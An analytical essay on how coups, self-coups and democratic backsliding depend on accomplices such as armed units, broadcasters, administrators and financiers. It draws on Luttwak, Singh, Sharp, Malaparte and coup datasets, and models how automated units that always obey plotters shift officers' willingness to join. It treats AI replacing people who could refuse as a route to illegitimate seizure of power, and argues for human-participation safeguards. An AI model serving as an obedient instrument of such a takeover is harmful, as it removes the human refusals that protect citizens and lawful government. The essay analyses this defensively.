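# What coup plotters and autocrats had to control, and where AI safeguards should keep people necessary

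## Why seizing power has needed accomplices, and what AI changes

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting government. Leaders in office can also break the limits on their power, either in one illegal move, which political scientists call a self-coup, or gradually and often within the letter of the law, which is known as backsliding. All of these require other people's help. A general who wants the presidency needs officers who will move their units, and a president who wants to shut parliament needs guards who will bar the doors. Here, "accomplices" includes people who are deceived or merely obedient as well as those who are willing.

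Scholars have mostly studied accomplices to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. The subject has recently come up in AI governance too, because if a machine can do an accomplice's work, that person loses the chance to refuse.

### Coup, self-coup and backsliding

John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright (Asia Times, 2024) give Chile in 1973 as a classic coup: the army under General Augusto Pinochet ousted Salvador Allende's government and imposed military rule. Less obvious cases need a definition. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares 14 earlier sources and offers a standard one: a coup is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or another part of the state to remove the chief executive, whether or not it involves violence. This excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979, because foreigners carried it out, but includes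 the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, which Iranians carried out, whatever help they had from the CIA.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, define a self-coup as a chief executive's illegal effort to hold onto, consolidate or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down, using coercion or the threat of it. In July 2021, for example, President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed parliament and the judiciary to expand the powers of the presidency, and he was still in office more than three years later. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of coups because the chief executive was the perpetrator, not the target. But Gabriel Naudé, the French scholar who first wrote seriously about coups, used the word in 1639 for bold acts by princes against the common law, as Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues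 (2022) recount in *Forum*. The word came to cover attacks on rulers as well only after the French Revolution, and Cold War scholars then narrowed it largely to actions by armies.

Haggard and Kaufman's *Backsliding* defines backsliding as the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms by a duly elected government. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg found that nearly a quarter of the world's nations were going through it in 2025. Hungary under Viktor Orbán is a much-cited case. Ptak (2026), reporting from Budapest for The Washington Times, described an electoral system long seen as tilted in Orbán's favour, with helpful district lines and a media landscape dominated by the government's allies. Voters still ended his 16 years of rule in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won nearly 70% of the seats in parliament (Chatham House, *Hungary election*,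 2026).

Coups, self-coups and democratic backsliding are distinguished mainly by legality and speed, but neither separates them cleanly. In 2017 President Evo Morales of Bolivia extended presidential term limits through the legislature and the courts. Chin and Wright consider this a possible blow to democracy but not a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional. Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), counts coups as a form of backsliding, while Haggard and Kaufman exclude them. Goldsmith, in *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), complains that scholars do not even agree on where and when self-coups have happened.

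Pion-Berlin and colleagues found nine self-coups in democracies between 1951 and 2021, while Chin and Wright count 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945. Part of the difference is probably that around 40% of the attempts on Chin and Wright's list were meant to undermine a vote or keep its winner out of office, whereas Pion-Berlin and colleagues look for an attack on another branch of government. A claim such as "most self-coups succeed" therefore depends on which list it uses.

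The three routes depend on different people. Armed forces can bring down a government by themselves. Presidents "need co-conspirators", Pion-Berlin and colleagues write, because they may have no means of coercion of their own, and no court or parliament will voluntarily comply with an order outside the constitution. A backsliding leader needs votes rather than soldiers in the streets. Haggard and Kaufman argue that such a leader cannot make the crucial changes to laws and institutions without a compliant legislature.

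### Four functions, and the difference between taking power and keeping it

It helps to sort accomplices by function, meaning a kind of work that a usurper needs done. Four functions come up repeatedly.

- **Armed units.** Somebody has to command the soldiers, police and guards who can occupy a building or keep others out of it.
- **Broadcasting.** Somebody has to tell the public, and the rest of the army, who is now in charge.
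- **The capital's administration.** Officials in ministries and city offices have to carry out the new orders.
- **Finance.** The treasury and the central bank have to go on paying salaries and bills.

Legislators and judges do not fit neatly into any of these four functions. They supply legality, or the appearance of it, which affects how readily people in all four obey.

Seizing power takes hours or days, and the early hours mostly involve the first two functions. In a recent example from Niger, soldiers opened fire at the main airport of the capital, Niamey, around midnight on 28 August 2026 and took fellow soldiers hostage at the air base there. Others tried to enter the presidential palace. According to *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026), soldiers blocked access to the palace and to national television, and the state channel went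 off the air for just over an hour. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard that came to retake the base, and held out until Russian troops joined the fight on the ground and from the air. The mutiny was over by late Saturday.

Other attempts have been even shorter. In Benin in December 2025, a group of soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Officials announced several hours later that the takeover had failed, according to Associated Press' *Benin is the latest African country to experience a coup* (2025). The soldiers had achieved little beyond the broadcast. In South Korea a year earlier, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at roughly 10:30 in the evening and had announced on television by about 4:30 the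 next morning that he would rescind it, according to the timeline in *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*.

Holding power takes weeks or years and involves many more people. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the ruler whom the Nigerien mutineers failed to dislodge, had taken power in a coup in 2023. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of military coups, describes what followed in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The regime dissolved the political parties. Officers with personal ties to Tchiani moved into sensitive posts and gained influence across the bureaucracy. In 2025 Tchiani became transitional president, which extended military rule to at least 2030. He still depended on rank-and-file soldiers. Also in 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and supply shortages, and they detained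 the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

Guinea-Bissau's army took power on 26 November 2025, and General Horta N'Tam took the oath as head of state the next day. He promised a one-year transition followed by elections. A year later, the transition was dragging on and the regime had turned to repression, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

Administration and finance presumably matter more in this longer phase, because a junta can last a night without paying anyone, but not many months. The usual measure of a coup's success does not capture this. Powell and Thyne code a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". It excludes from the successes cases such as the Soviet attempt of 1991, whose leaders displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. But a refusal that starts to have an effect in the third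 week, say by central bank officials, comes too late to change how the coup is coded.

### Why the number of accomplices matters

Suppose a plot needs *n* people to comply, and each complies with probability *p* whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is *pⁿ*. If each person is 90% likely to comply, that chance is about 12% with 20 people, 59% with five, and 90% with one. The larger group is more likely to fail because it has more people who might refuse, and on average two of the 20 will.

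| People who must all comply | Each complies with probability 0.5 | Each complies with probability 0.9 | Each complies with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 12% | 82% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

A plotter can improve the odds by needing fewer people or by finding more reliable ones. If each person is 90% likely to comply, cutting the number needed from 20 to five raises the chance that all of them comply from 12% to 59%. Keeping all 20 but making each 99% likely to comply raises it from 12% to 82%. The choice of people in a safeguard therefore matters as much as their number. Adding a person who is almost certain to comply hardly changes the plotter's chance, while adding one who is as likely to refuse as to comply halves it.

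The calculation also assumes that the plotter can't replace anyone on the list, so a single refusal stops the plot. If 25 people could do the work and any 20 were enough, the plot would survive up to five refusals. With each person still 90% likely to comply, its chance of success would rise from 12% to 97%.

Independence is also an assumption, and a poor one for soldiers who can see what the next regiment is doing. The next section drops this assumption and treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what most others will do.

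AI might make refusal pointless by replacing the people who could refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that with systems much more capable than those of April 2025, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likewise written that today's autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders" (quoted by Magee on The Health Care Blog). This raises the question of which functions most need a human requirement, meaning a rule or technical measure that prevents the work from going ahead unless a set number of people take part and can refuse.

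### What the evidence can and cannot show

Every coup and self-coup on record took place without advanced AI. These cases can show that usurpers needed a function and that the people who performed it could refuse, but not that only people can perform it. For example, if no junta had ever lasted without its central bank's staff, that would show that the payments have to be made, but it would leave open whether software could make them.

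Theories of coups explain why one function should matter more than another, but more than one theory can usually explain the same coup. Datasets help test these theories because they include failed coups as well as successful ones. The largest registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, comprising 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Conspiracies are the least reliable part of any such count. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours. They argue that large news organisations often miss them and that governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. When they checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, they could not verify that 171 had happened, and in another 167 nobody had openly challenged the executive.

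A colonel who sounds out a few fellow officers and gives up when they refuse will hardly ever appear in the data. The recorded attempts come disproportionately from people who expected others to go along with them. Comparisons between successful and failed attempts therefore probably understate how often refusal has prevented coups, though nobody can say by how much.

Case histories get closer to the people involved. They can show who received an order, who balked, and what happened in the next hour. But several things often happen at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them decided the outcome. In Niamey, the presidential guard stayed loyal and Russian forces attacked the air base. Moscow's ambassador credited the Russians, but he had an interest in doing so. South Korea poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find that military backing separates successful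 self-coups from failed ones. Yet Yoon had loyalists in crucial command positions, and GIGA, a German research institute, attributes his failure to swift and united resistance by opposition parties and civil society. Chin and Wright take a middle position, that overt military support helps but is not always decisive. One case cannot settle the question, but it can show that a rule drawn from a few dozen earlier cases has exceptions.

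Court records add sworn testimony and documents that the participants never meant to publish. Most come from trials of plotters who failed or rulers who later fell, since a usurper still in power seldom stands trial, and the witnesses often have reason to play down their own guilt. The sums recorded in accounts of bribery give a rough idea of which refusals a ruler feared, since a ruler who pays a judge or a broadcaster every month evidently cannot count on the same cooperation for nothing. They do not show that the ruler would have fallen without paying.

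There is much less evidence about AI itself. Scenario studies make arguments about systems more capable than those their authors had seen, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Documents from AI companies state intentions. The constitution that Anthropic has written for its model Claude tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. In a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". This is good evidence of how the company wants Claude to behave, but testing is needed to show whether a model would refuse under pressure when the order comes with a plausible story. Records of what armies, ministries, broadcasters and banks now hand over to AI can show that a system does part of a job, but not that it could do the whole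 job if the staff walked out.

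## What theories of the coup say must be controlled

Writers on coups disagree about what plotters must control. In 1931 the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte chose the state's technical services, such as power stations, railways and telephones. Edward Luttwak, an American strategist whose handbook on coups appeared in 1968, starts with the armed units close enough to the capital to intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, writing in 2014, thinks the outcome depends on whether officers come to believe that the coup has already succeeded. Gene Sharp and Adam Roberts, who studied civilian resistance, focus on the officials and citizens who must keep obeying after the plotters seize power. This matters for safeguards because each theory implies that a different group of people could stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

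### The state as a machine

Malaparte, in *Coup d'État*, compared eight attempts to seize power, but his model was the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, then Russia's capital, in October 1917. Tom Clark's blog reprinted his chapter on it in 2010 as *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*. In it, Malaparte defends Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, against the charge of incompetence. Kerensky knew a rising was coming, and he set his roughly 20,000 reliable men in the city to guard the palaces, the ministries, the general headquarters and the telephone and telegraph exchanges. The main power station had no guard. Its manager had been asking for one for five days, and when three sailors from the insurrection turned up, he assumed they were the guard.

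Leon Trotsky directed the insurrection with a storming party of only about a thousand workers, soldiers and sailors, who worked with railwaymen, engineers and telegraphists. Other Bolshevik leaders thought the attempt hopeless without a general strike, and Kerensky had persuaded the trade union leaders to stay neutral. According to Malaparte, Trotsky replied that an insurrection was like an engine, which only people with technical skills could start or stop.

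Malaparte's argument has some force, because ministers can't govern if their orders can't leave the building, however many cadets guard it, and soldiers who occupy a telephone exchange may not know how to run it. If he is right, skilled workers hold a veto that a government focused on defending its palaces is likely to overlook.

Malaparte's history is less reliable than his argument. He relied partly on conversations in Russia in 1929, when Stalin's and Trotsky's supporters were already fighting over who deserved the credit. Trotsky's history of the revolution treats technique as the last step, after long political preparation of workers and soldiers. The Bolsheviks' military organisation in Moscow, for instance, agreed unanimously that they should take power but had not settled how. Malaparte himself describes some 200,000 deserters camping in the streets of Petrograd, so it is hard to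 know whether a thousand people with the right skills would have been enough in a city whose soldiers wanted to fight for the government.

In *Coup d'État*, the revised edition of his handbook, Luttwak (2016) also compares the state to a machine, but he is thinking of the chain of command. He argues that coups became feasible only when states acquired professional bureaucracies and standing armies that did not belong personally to the ruler. People in such organisations carry out an order if it comes from the right office at the right level. A coup takes over a small but critical part of the state and uses it to separate the government from the rest. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of how regimes protect themselves, says Luttwak's book has influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups.

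Luttwak puts armed units first because plotters are usually few, and a single loyal formation can defeat them even if most of the army and nearly all of the public stay neutral. But few formations are in a position to do so. Portugal's armed forces numbered about 150,000 in 1967, but most of the troops were in Africa, and many of those at home lacked transport or training. Luttwak reckons that only three or four battalions, perhaps 4,000 people (less than 3% of the armed forces), could have affected events in Lisbon before a new government had established itself.

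Luttwak thinks plotters can usually leave parties, unions and churches until after the coup, unless those groups can act directly. Russia's railway union did so in August 1917, when it refused to run the trains as General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd. Luttwak calls this decisive, and Malaparte makes much the same point about technicians. Luttwak also thinks modern equipment has made armies' own technicians more important. If a tenth of the people in an ordinary unit near the capital stop cooperating, the unit loses about a tenth of its effectiveness, but if a unit has to reach the capital by air, the refusal of perhaps 1% could keep it out altogether.

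Many rulers keep several armed forces under separate command so that none can seize power alone, a practice called counterbalancing. Luttwak considers this by far the most important precaution against a coup and cites South Korea as a warning. In 1977, under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean raids, the country merged three military security services into one. Two years later an assassin killed President Park Chung Hee, and Chun Doo Hwan, who commanded the merged service, used it to take power. Luttwak is sure this could not have happened with three competing services, though one case can't establish that.

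High office does not guarantee control of the units either. Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's minister of defence, was the most powerful man in the country after the king. In August 1972 air force jets, reportedly acting on his orders, fired on the king's airliner. The king survived, loyal troops came to protect him, and other loyal troops arrested hundreds of people at the rebels' air base. Oufkir, who had a heavily annotated copy of Luttwak's book on his desk, was dead by the end of the day.

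### Battle, election or coordination game

In *Seizing Power*, Singh sets out three models of how a coup unfolds. He tests them on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and on case histories that draw on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

One model treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this model mainly with Luttwak and explains why Singh rejects it. Both sides in a coup belong to the country they want to rule and don't want to ruin it in a civil war, so they hold back, and the losing side usually surrenders or runs away. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, credits Singh's account with explaining why coups are rarely bloody.

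A second model treats a coup as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Orbach once heard a historian describe the July 1944 plot against Hitler as the last ballot in Nazi Germany, with only the generals voting. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their decisions. They said self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers had pushed them towards whichever side looked more likely to win.

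Singh himself models a coup as a coordination game. Officers want to be on the side that most others choose, so they act on their beliefs about one another, as the political science site Good Authority explains. A popular coup can therefore fail if officers expect one another to stay loyal, and a hated one can succeed if they expect one another to give in. For example, Singh argues that Hugo Chávez's attempt against Venezuela's President Pérez failed, despite widespread support, because the plotters sent a garbled message.

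The model also explains why plotters so often target the radio station. An officer has to believe that the coup will succeed and that the other officers believe it too. In a 2019 interview, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, Singh explained that a national broadcast creates both beliefs because everyone hears it at once and knows that everyone else has heard it. He contrasted this with a tweet by the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó. A unit commander who saw the tweet could not tell how many others in the army had seen it, and had good reason to think few had, since following Guaidó's account might attract the attention of military intelligence.

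Singh thinks control of broadcasting matters more than firepower, but only because broadcasts affect the people who have the firepower. His best evidence is probably the failed Soviet coup of 1991. Its leaders had far more force than their opponents, so on the battle model they should have won, but they stopped trusting their troops to obey.

Singh and Luttwak are closer than these labels suggest. Luttwak describes a coup as a form of politics that uses guns "as an aid to persuasion", and notes that coups rarely succeed if the guns are used much. He also expects senior officers and officials with ties to the old regime to choose sides by estimating the balance of forces. That is close to a coordination game, though Luttwak gives less attention to what each thinks the others' estimates are.

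### An illustration with ten units

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an army has ten units and a coup succeeds if at least six join it. Each unit's commander must decide without knowing what the others will do. Joining a winning coup is worth 2 to a commander, and joining a losing one is worth −6 because the penalty for failed treason is severe. Staying out is worth 0 either way.

If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, a commander who joins can expect 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 6. This is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75, so a commander joins only if success looks more than 75% likely.

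Suppose one commander has no idea what the other nine will do, and gives each of them an independent 50% chance of joining. If this commander joins, the coup needs at least five of the other nine to succeed. Five or more is exactly as likely as four or fewer, so the chance of success is 50%, and the commander stays out. If all ten reason this way, nobody joins, even if all of them want the coup to succeed.

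Now suppose that three of the ten units are automated and sure to obey the plotters. With the commander's own unit, that makes four, so the coup needs only two of the remaining six, which still have human commanders. Those six people's choices can combine in 64 equally likely ways. Nobody joins in one of them, and exactly one person joins in six. The coup succeeds in the other 57, so its chance of success is 57/64, or about 89%, and the commander joins.

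| Automated units sure to obey the plotters | Other human commanders who must join | Chance of success if this commander joins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 50% | Stay out |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 64% | Stay out |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 77% | Join |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 89% | Join |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 97% | Join |

The human commanders are just as loyal in each row. With three automated units, the plotters still need three of the seven people, so five refusals would stop them. But a commander who expects at least two of the others to go along sees no point in refusing. Partial automation can therefore change what the remaining people do, as well as reduce their number. The calculation in the previous section leaves out this effect because it gave each person a fixed probability of complying.

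The size of the effect depends on what the commanders believe about one another. If they expect their colleagues to act as a block, with an even chance that all of them join or none does, three automated units make no difference. The chance of success stays at 50%, because if none joins, one commander and three automated units are still two units short. Automation also doesn't change the decision of a commander who is fairly sure the others will stay loyal. Without automation, joining becomes worthwhile only if a commander thinks each colleague is about 61% likely to join. With three automated units the threshold falls to about 39%, so a commander who puts the likelihood at 30% stays out in both cases.

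Control of the automated units matters just as much. If the three were certain to obey the lawful government, the plotters would need five of the other six human commanders, and the chance of success would fall to 7/64, or about 11%. Requiring people to take part before the three units can move would bring back the doubt that had kept the commander out. All the commanders would have to know about this requirement, because a secret safeguard might stop the machines during the coup but would not affect anyone's guess beforehand about who will win.

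### Obedience after the first night

In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Bruce Jenkins point out that holding a railway yard gives plotters no control over transport if the railway workers won't run the trains, and that holding a parliament building gives them no control over its members. After the initial seizure, the plotters need time to gain that control. They need judges, administrators, police, prison officers, journalists and technicians to keep working under new orders, and they need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to give those orders. Sharp and Jenkins recommend denying them both cooperation and legitimacy, so that the coup "may die of political starvation".

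On this theory, the first function to protect is administration in the widest sense, and thousands or millions of people can refuse, far more than Luttwak's three or four battalions.

Much of the historical evidence comes from *Civil Resistance to Military Coups* (Roberts 1975), which examines two failed coups: the Kapp Putsch in Berlin in 1920, which strikers and officials helped to defeat, and the revolt of French generals in Algiers in 1961. Sharp and Jenkins base their account of Algiers on Roberts's. On the night of 21 April, French units that opposed President Charles de Gaulle's retreat from Algeria seized the city, but to succeed they also had to replace the government in Paris. Two days later, in a broadcast also heard in Algeria, de Gaulle forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders. Ten million workers in France then held a one-hour strike.

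In Algeria, pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of the rebels' reach, and others pretended to have mechanical trouble. Many soldiers stayed in their barracks. Officials hid documents, and orders and files went missing. The regiment that had taken the city left during the night of 25 April. Three people had probably died.

Each of the four theories can explain part of this. The pilots were technicians of the kind Malaparte had in mind. Luttwak's test of whether a unit matters is whether it can reach the capital, and the rebel units could not do so without the pilots' planes. De Gaulle's speech let every conscript know that the others had heard the same order, as Singh would emphasise. Only Sharp and Roberts pay much attention to the clerks who lost the files. It is hard to say whether the lost files would have mattered if the planes had stayed, since the revolt lasted only four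 days.

Sharp and Jenkins pick cases in which resistance worked, and they acknowledge that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. Their cases can show that resistance is sometimes enough, but not how often. Later work in the same tradition, such as ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), refers to dozens of occasions in recent decades. But the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010) observes that little has been written about opposition to coups, and calls for more studies of both successful and unsuccessful resistance. It adds that people may find a leader's seizure of extra powers harder to resist than an ordinary coup, because the seizure is less obviously illegitimate.

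Luttwak agrees with Sharp about some countries. Plotters could carry out a coup in Britain, he writes, but they probably could not stay in power for long, because the public and the bureaucracy would restore a legitimate government. In poor countries where most people take no part in politics, he expects people to accept the new rulers. A village official keeps obeying district headquarters as long as it pays the salaries. Senior officials mostly do nothing, which is all the plotters need from them, but they can bargain for better pay and posts because they are "collectively indispensable". Any technology that made them dispensable would weaken their bargaining position and their power to refuse.

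Singh is more sceptical, concluding that civilians matter little during a coup unless they have strong influence over officers, and that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. Part of this disagreement may come from how he measures success. Like Powell and Thyne, he counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least a week, according to the definition that Anderson (2016) quotes from Singh's book in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. His findings are therefore good evidence about the first week, but Sharp and Roberts are also interested in what comes later.

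### Orbach's objections to Singh

Orbach, who has written books on the 1944 plot against Hitler and on rebellion in the Japanese army, finds the coordination theory useful and generally valid. But he thinks some of the conclusions Singh draws from it go too far, and he doubts that the evidence is broad enough to support them.

Orbach finds the choice of 1950 to 2000 arbitrary because it leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China between 1915 and 1937, and imperial Japan, while including many African and Latin American coups from the years of decolonisation and the Cold War. This is the weaker of his complaints about method. A worldwide dataset will contain many African and Latin American coups if that is where soldiers were attempting them, and Orbach doesn't show that adding the earlier cases would reverse the results. The second half of the twentieth century is also a better guide to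 today's armies than warlord China is.

He also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, so his conclusions may reflect conditions there. Staying in one country did let Singh compare coups from the top, the middle and the bottom of the same army, where much else stayed constant. He chose the Soviet coup as a hard test, because the senior officers all supported it and it still failed. But the interviews can't show that politics means little to officers in general. Ghana had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981, and after the first few, its officers may well have learned to back whichever side they expected to win. Anderson similarly argues that a coup in a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one in a country like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with an established democracy.

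Orbach's main argument is about ideology and civilians. On 20 July 1944, while nobody was sure whether Hitler had survived the bomb, many officers believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army was with them. So far this fits Singh's theory. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and late in the afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive. Even earlier supporters began to desert. The plotters kept claiming that everyone had joined them, but nobody believed them any more. Both sides assumed that German soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow their generals against him while he lived.

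The Tokyo rebellion of February 1936 is Orbach's example of civilian influence. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. The army's senior command was divided, and in the first hours the rebels' sympathisers had the better positions. The emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. By then the rebels had lost, but ending the rebellion took another three days because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the middle of Tokyo.

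Singh's theory can accommodate both cases. A German officer who despised Hitler still had to consider whether his men and the other generals would follow the plotters, and Nazi ideology affected whether they would. The emperor's order worked because every officer knew that the others would obey it. Singh also makes an exception for civilians with strong influence over officers, and a divine emperor is a very clear example. But these cases contradict his flat claim that ideology is irrelevant. Ideology helps determine which claims about other people officers will believe, so a plotter can't broadcast just any claim and expect officers to believe it.

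Singh's emphasis on broadcasting seems dated to Orbach because the plotters in Turkey's failed 2016 coup broadcast from a major television station and still lost. Luttwak had already written that taking "the radio station" gains plotters little when there are many broadcasters and social media. Singh's point about simultaneity partly answers this objection. More channels do not automatically replace a single broadcast that everyone knows everyone else has heard, and they may make it harder for anyone, including plotters, to create a shared belief. Orbach concludes that neither side can now silence the other, so each will have to compete to persuade people, which he thinks makes coups much more like election campaigns than Singh allows.

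Defending Singh this way risks making the theory impossible to refute. Almost anything that changes the result of a coup also changes what officers expect, so a defender can always say that expectations decided the outcome. A better test would be a case in which the plotters successfully shaped expectations and still lost. Rabinowitz thinks Singh's own book contains one. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messaging and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. Singh treats this as a coup that nearly succeeded through control of information. Rabinowitz thinks loyalty defeated it, which seems the more natural reading of how it ended.

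Singh's statistics have a similar problem. He finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and explains this by credibility, since people believe a general who announces that the army has changed sides. *Seizing Power* (Sutton 2016), a review of the book, points out that higher rank may also bring more hard power. Rank alone can't show whether others followed a general because they believed the announcement or feared the general's troops. The difference would also matter for automated forces. If generals win because people believe them, a false but convincing claim to control the machines could win over the human commanders, whereas a plotter would need actual control of the machines if generals win because of the troops they command.

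## What coup datasets show about armed units

Several teams of researchers have compiled lists of coups that can be used to check Singh's finding that senior officers succeed more often. On most of these lists, about half of all attempts succeed, and the leaders' position in the army makes a large difference to the outcome. The lists are much less useful for comparing soldiers with broadcasters or bankers, because they rarely record what broadcasters and bankers did.

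### Deciding what to count

The fighting in Niamey in August 2026 was hard to classify. The palace, the state broadcaster and the airport are the three usual targets of coups in the region, according to Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026). But Niger's defence minister at first called the attack a "mood movement", which sounds more like a mutiny over conditions. Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded it as a coup attempt the same day and said they would substantially revise their data within weeks.

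Powell and Thyne's original list covered 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. By October 2024 the list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups and regimes*, which uses their data. They count attempts by civilian members of the government as well as by soldiers. They argue that civilians often start a coup and the army decides later whether it will work, so a list limited to soldiers would leave out attempts that the army declined to join. In 1962, for example, an attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

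The Cline Center includes more kinds of event, such as conspiracies and self-coups. It requires at least two sources for each event and records the outcome, the kind of people who started it and what happened to the deposed leader. Its staff reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them. They took another 47 from Colpus, a dataset by John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright that distinguishes coups that change the regime from those that only replace its leader. The *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État*, by the same three scholars, covers 582 attempts in 108 countries since the Second World War, according to Library Journal's review.

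Two other datasets focus on coup leaders. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, started from Powell and Thyne's list, dropped 34 of its coups and added 37 others. They count only attempts by military officers, leave out mutinies and cases where they could not identify the plotters, and require a successful coup to last ten days instead of Powell and Thyne's seven. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, cover 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. They separate civilian from military leaders, and junior from middle-ranking and senior officers. Senior officers led the most coups, and civilians led only a small number.

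The table compares the lists for which figures on both attempts and successes are available. Albrecht and colleagues supply the figures for the lists by Singh, the political scientist Erica De Bruin and the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
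| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–October 2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The success rate can change noticeably with the definition of a coup. An older count of only the military coups in the Cline Center's data, for 1946 to 2005, gives 227 successes in 511 attempts, or 44%. The average is near one half, but rates also differ widely between countries. *Coups and regimes* reports that nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded and none of Venezuela's 13 did.

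### Who leads the coup

Albrecht and colleagues classify plotters by their position in politics as well as in the army. Their "elite officers" are defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. All other plotters are "combat officers", mostly from the middle and lower ranks. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts, or about 146, and combat officers in 29% of their 286, or about 83. Elite officers therefore led 40% of the attempts but about 64% of the successful ones.

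Singh classifies coup attempts by their leaders' rank alone, using three levels. The top level is usually generals, the middle is majors to colonels, and the bottom is captains down to enlisted soldiers. The middle and bottom levels together account for 197 of the 471 attempts in his data. He too finds that attempts led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed, as Orbach reports.

Singh describes the middle group as the officers in charge of the fighting units. If a coup depended only on the troops under the plotters' direct command, colonels should do at least as well as generals, who mostly command through other people. The colonels' lower success rate suggests that generals have an advantage because officers outside the plot obey them or acquiesce. This difference doesn't answer Sutton's question of whether those officers believe the general or fear the general's troops.

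Part of the gap probably arises because some coups are harder to carry out than others. In Egypt in 1952, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a coup against the regime from outside the political elite. Two years later, as a member of the junta, he pushed aside its figurehead, General Naguib. Albrecht and colleagues code the 1952 coup as a combat officer coup, although Naguib took part, and the 1954 coup as an elite officer coup, although Nasser was a colonel. Removing a colleague from a junta is presumably easier than overthrowing a regime, so the 76.4% doesn't measure how much a general's rank would improve the odds of the same plot.

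How coups are classified also affects the result. De Bruin's data include 381 of the 477 coups. She lists a general among the plotters in 49 that Albrecht and colleagues assign to combat officers, and no general in 40 that they assign to elite officers. The two classifications therefore differ on nearly a quarter of the shared cases. Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, and Singh found the same pattern with a different measure.

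### Small forces and the units that stand aside

These comparisons are based on who led each coup, not on what share of the army took part, so the evidence on troop numbers comes mostly from individual coups. Niger is a useful case because the same force, the Presidential Guard, was central to three coup attempts in just over five years.

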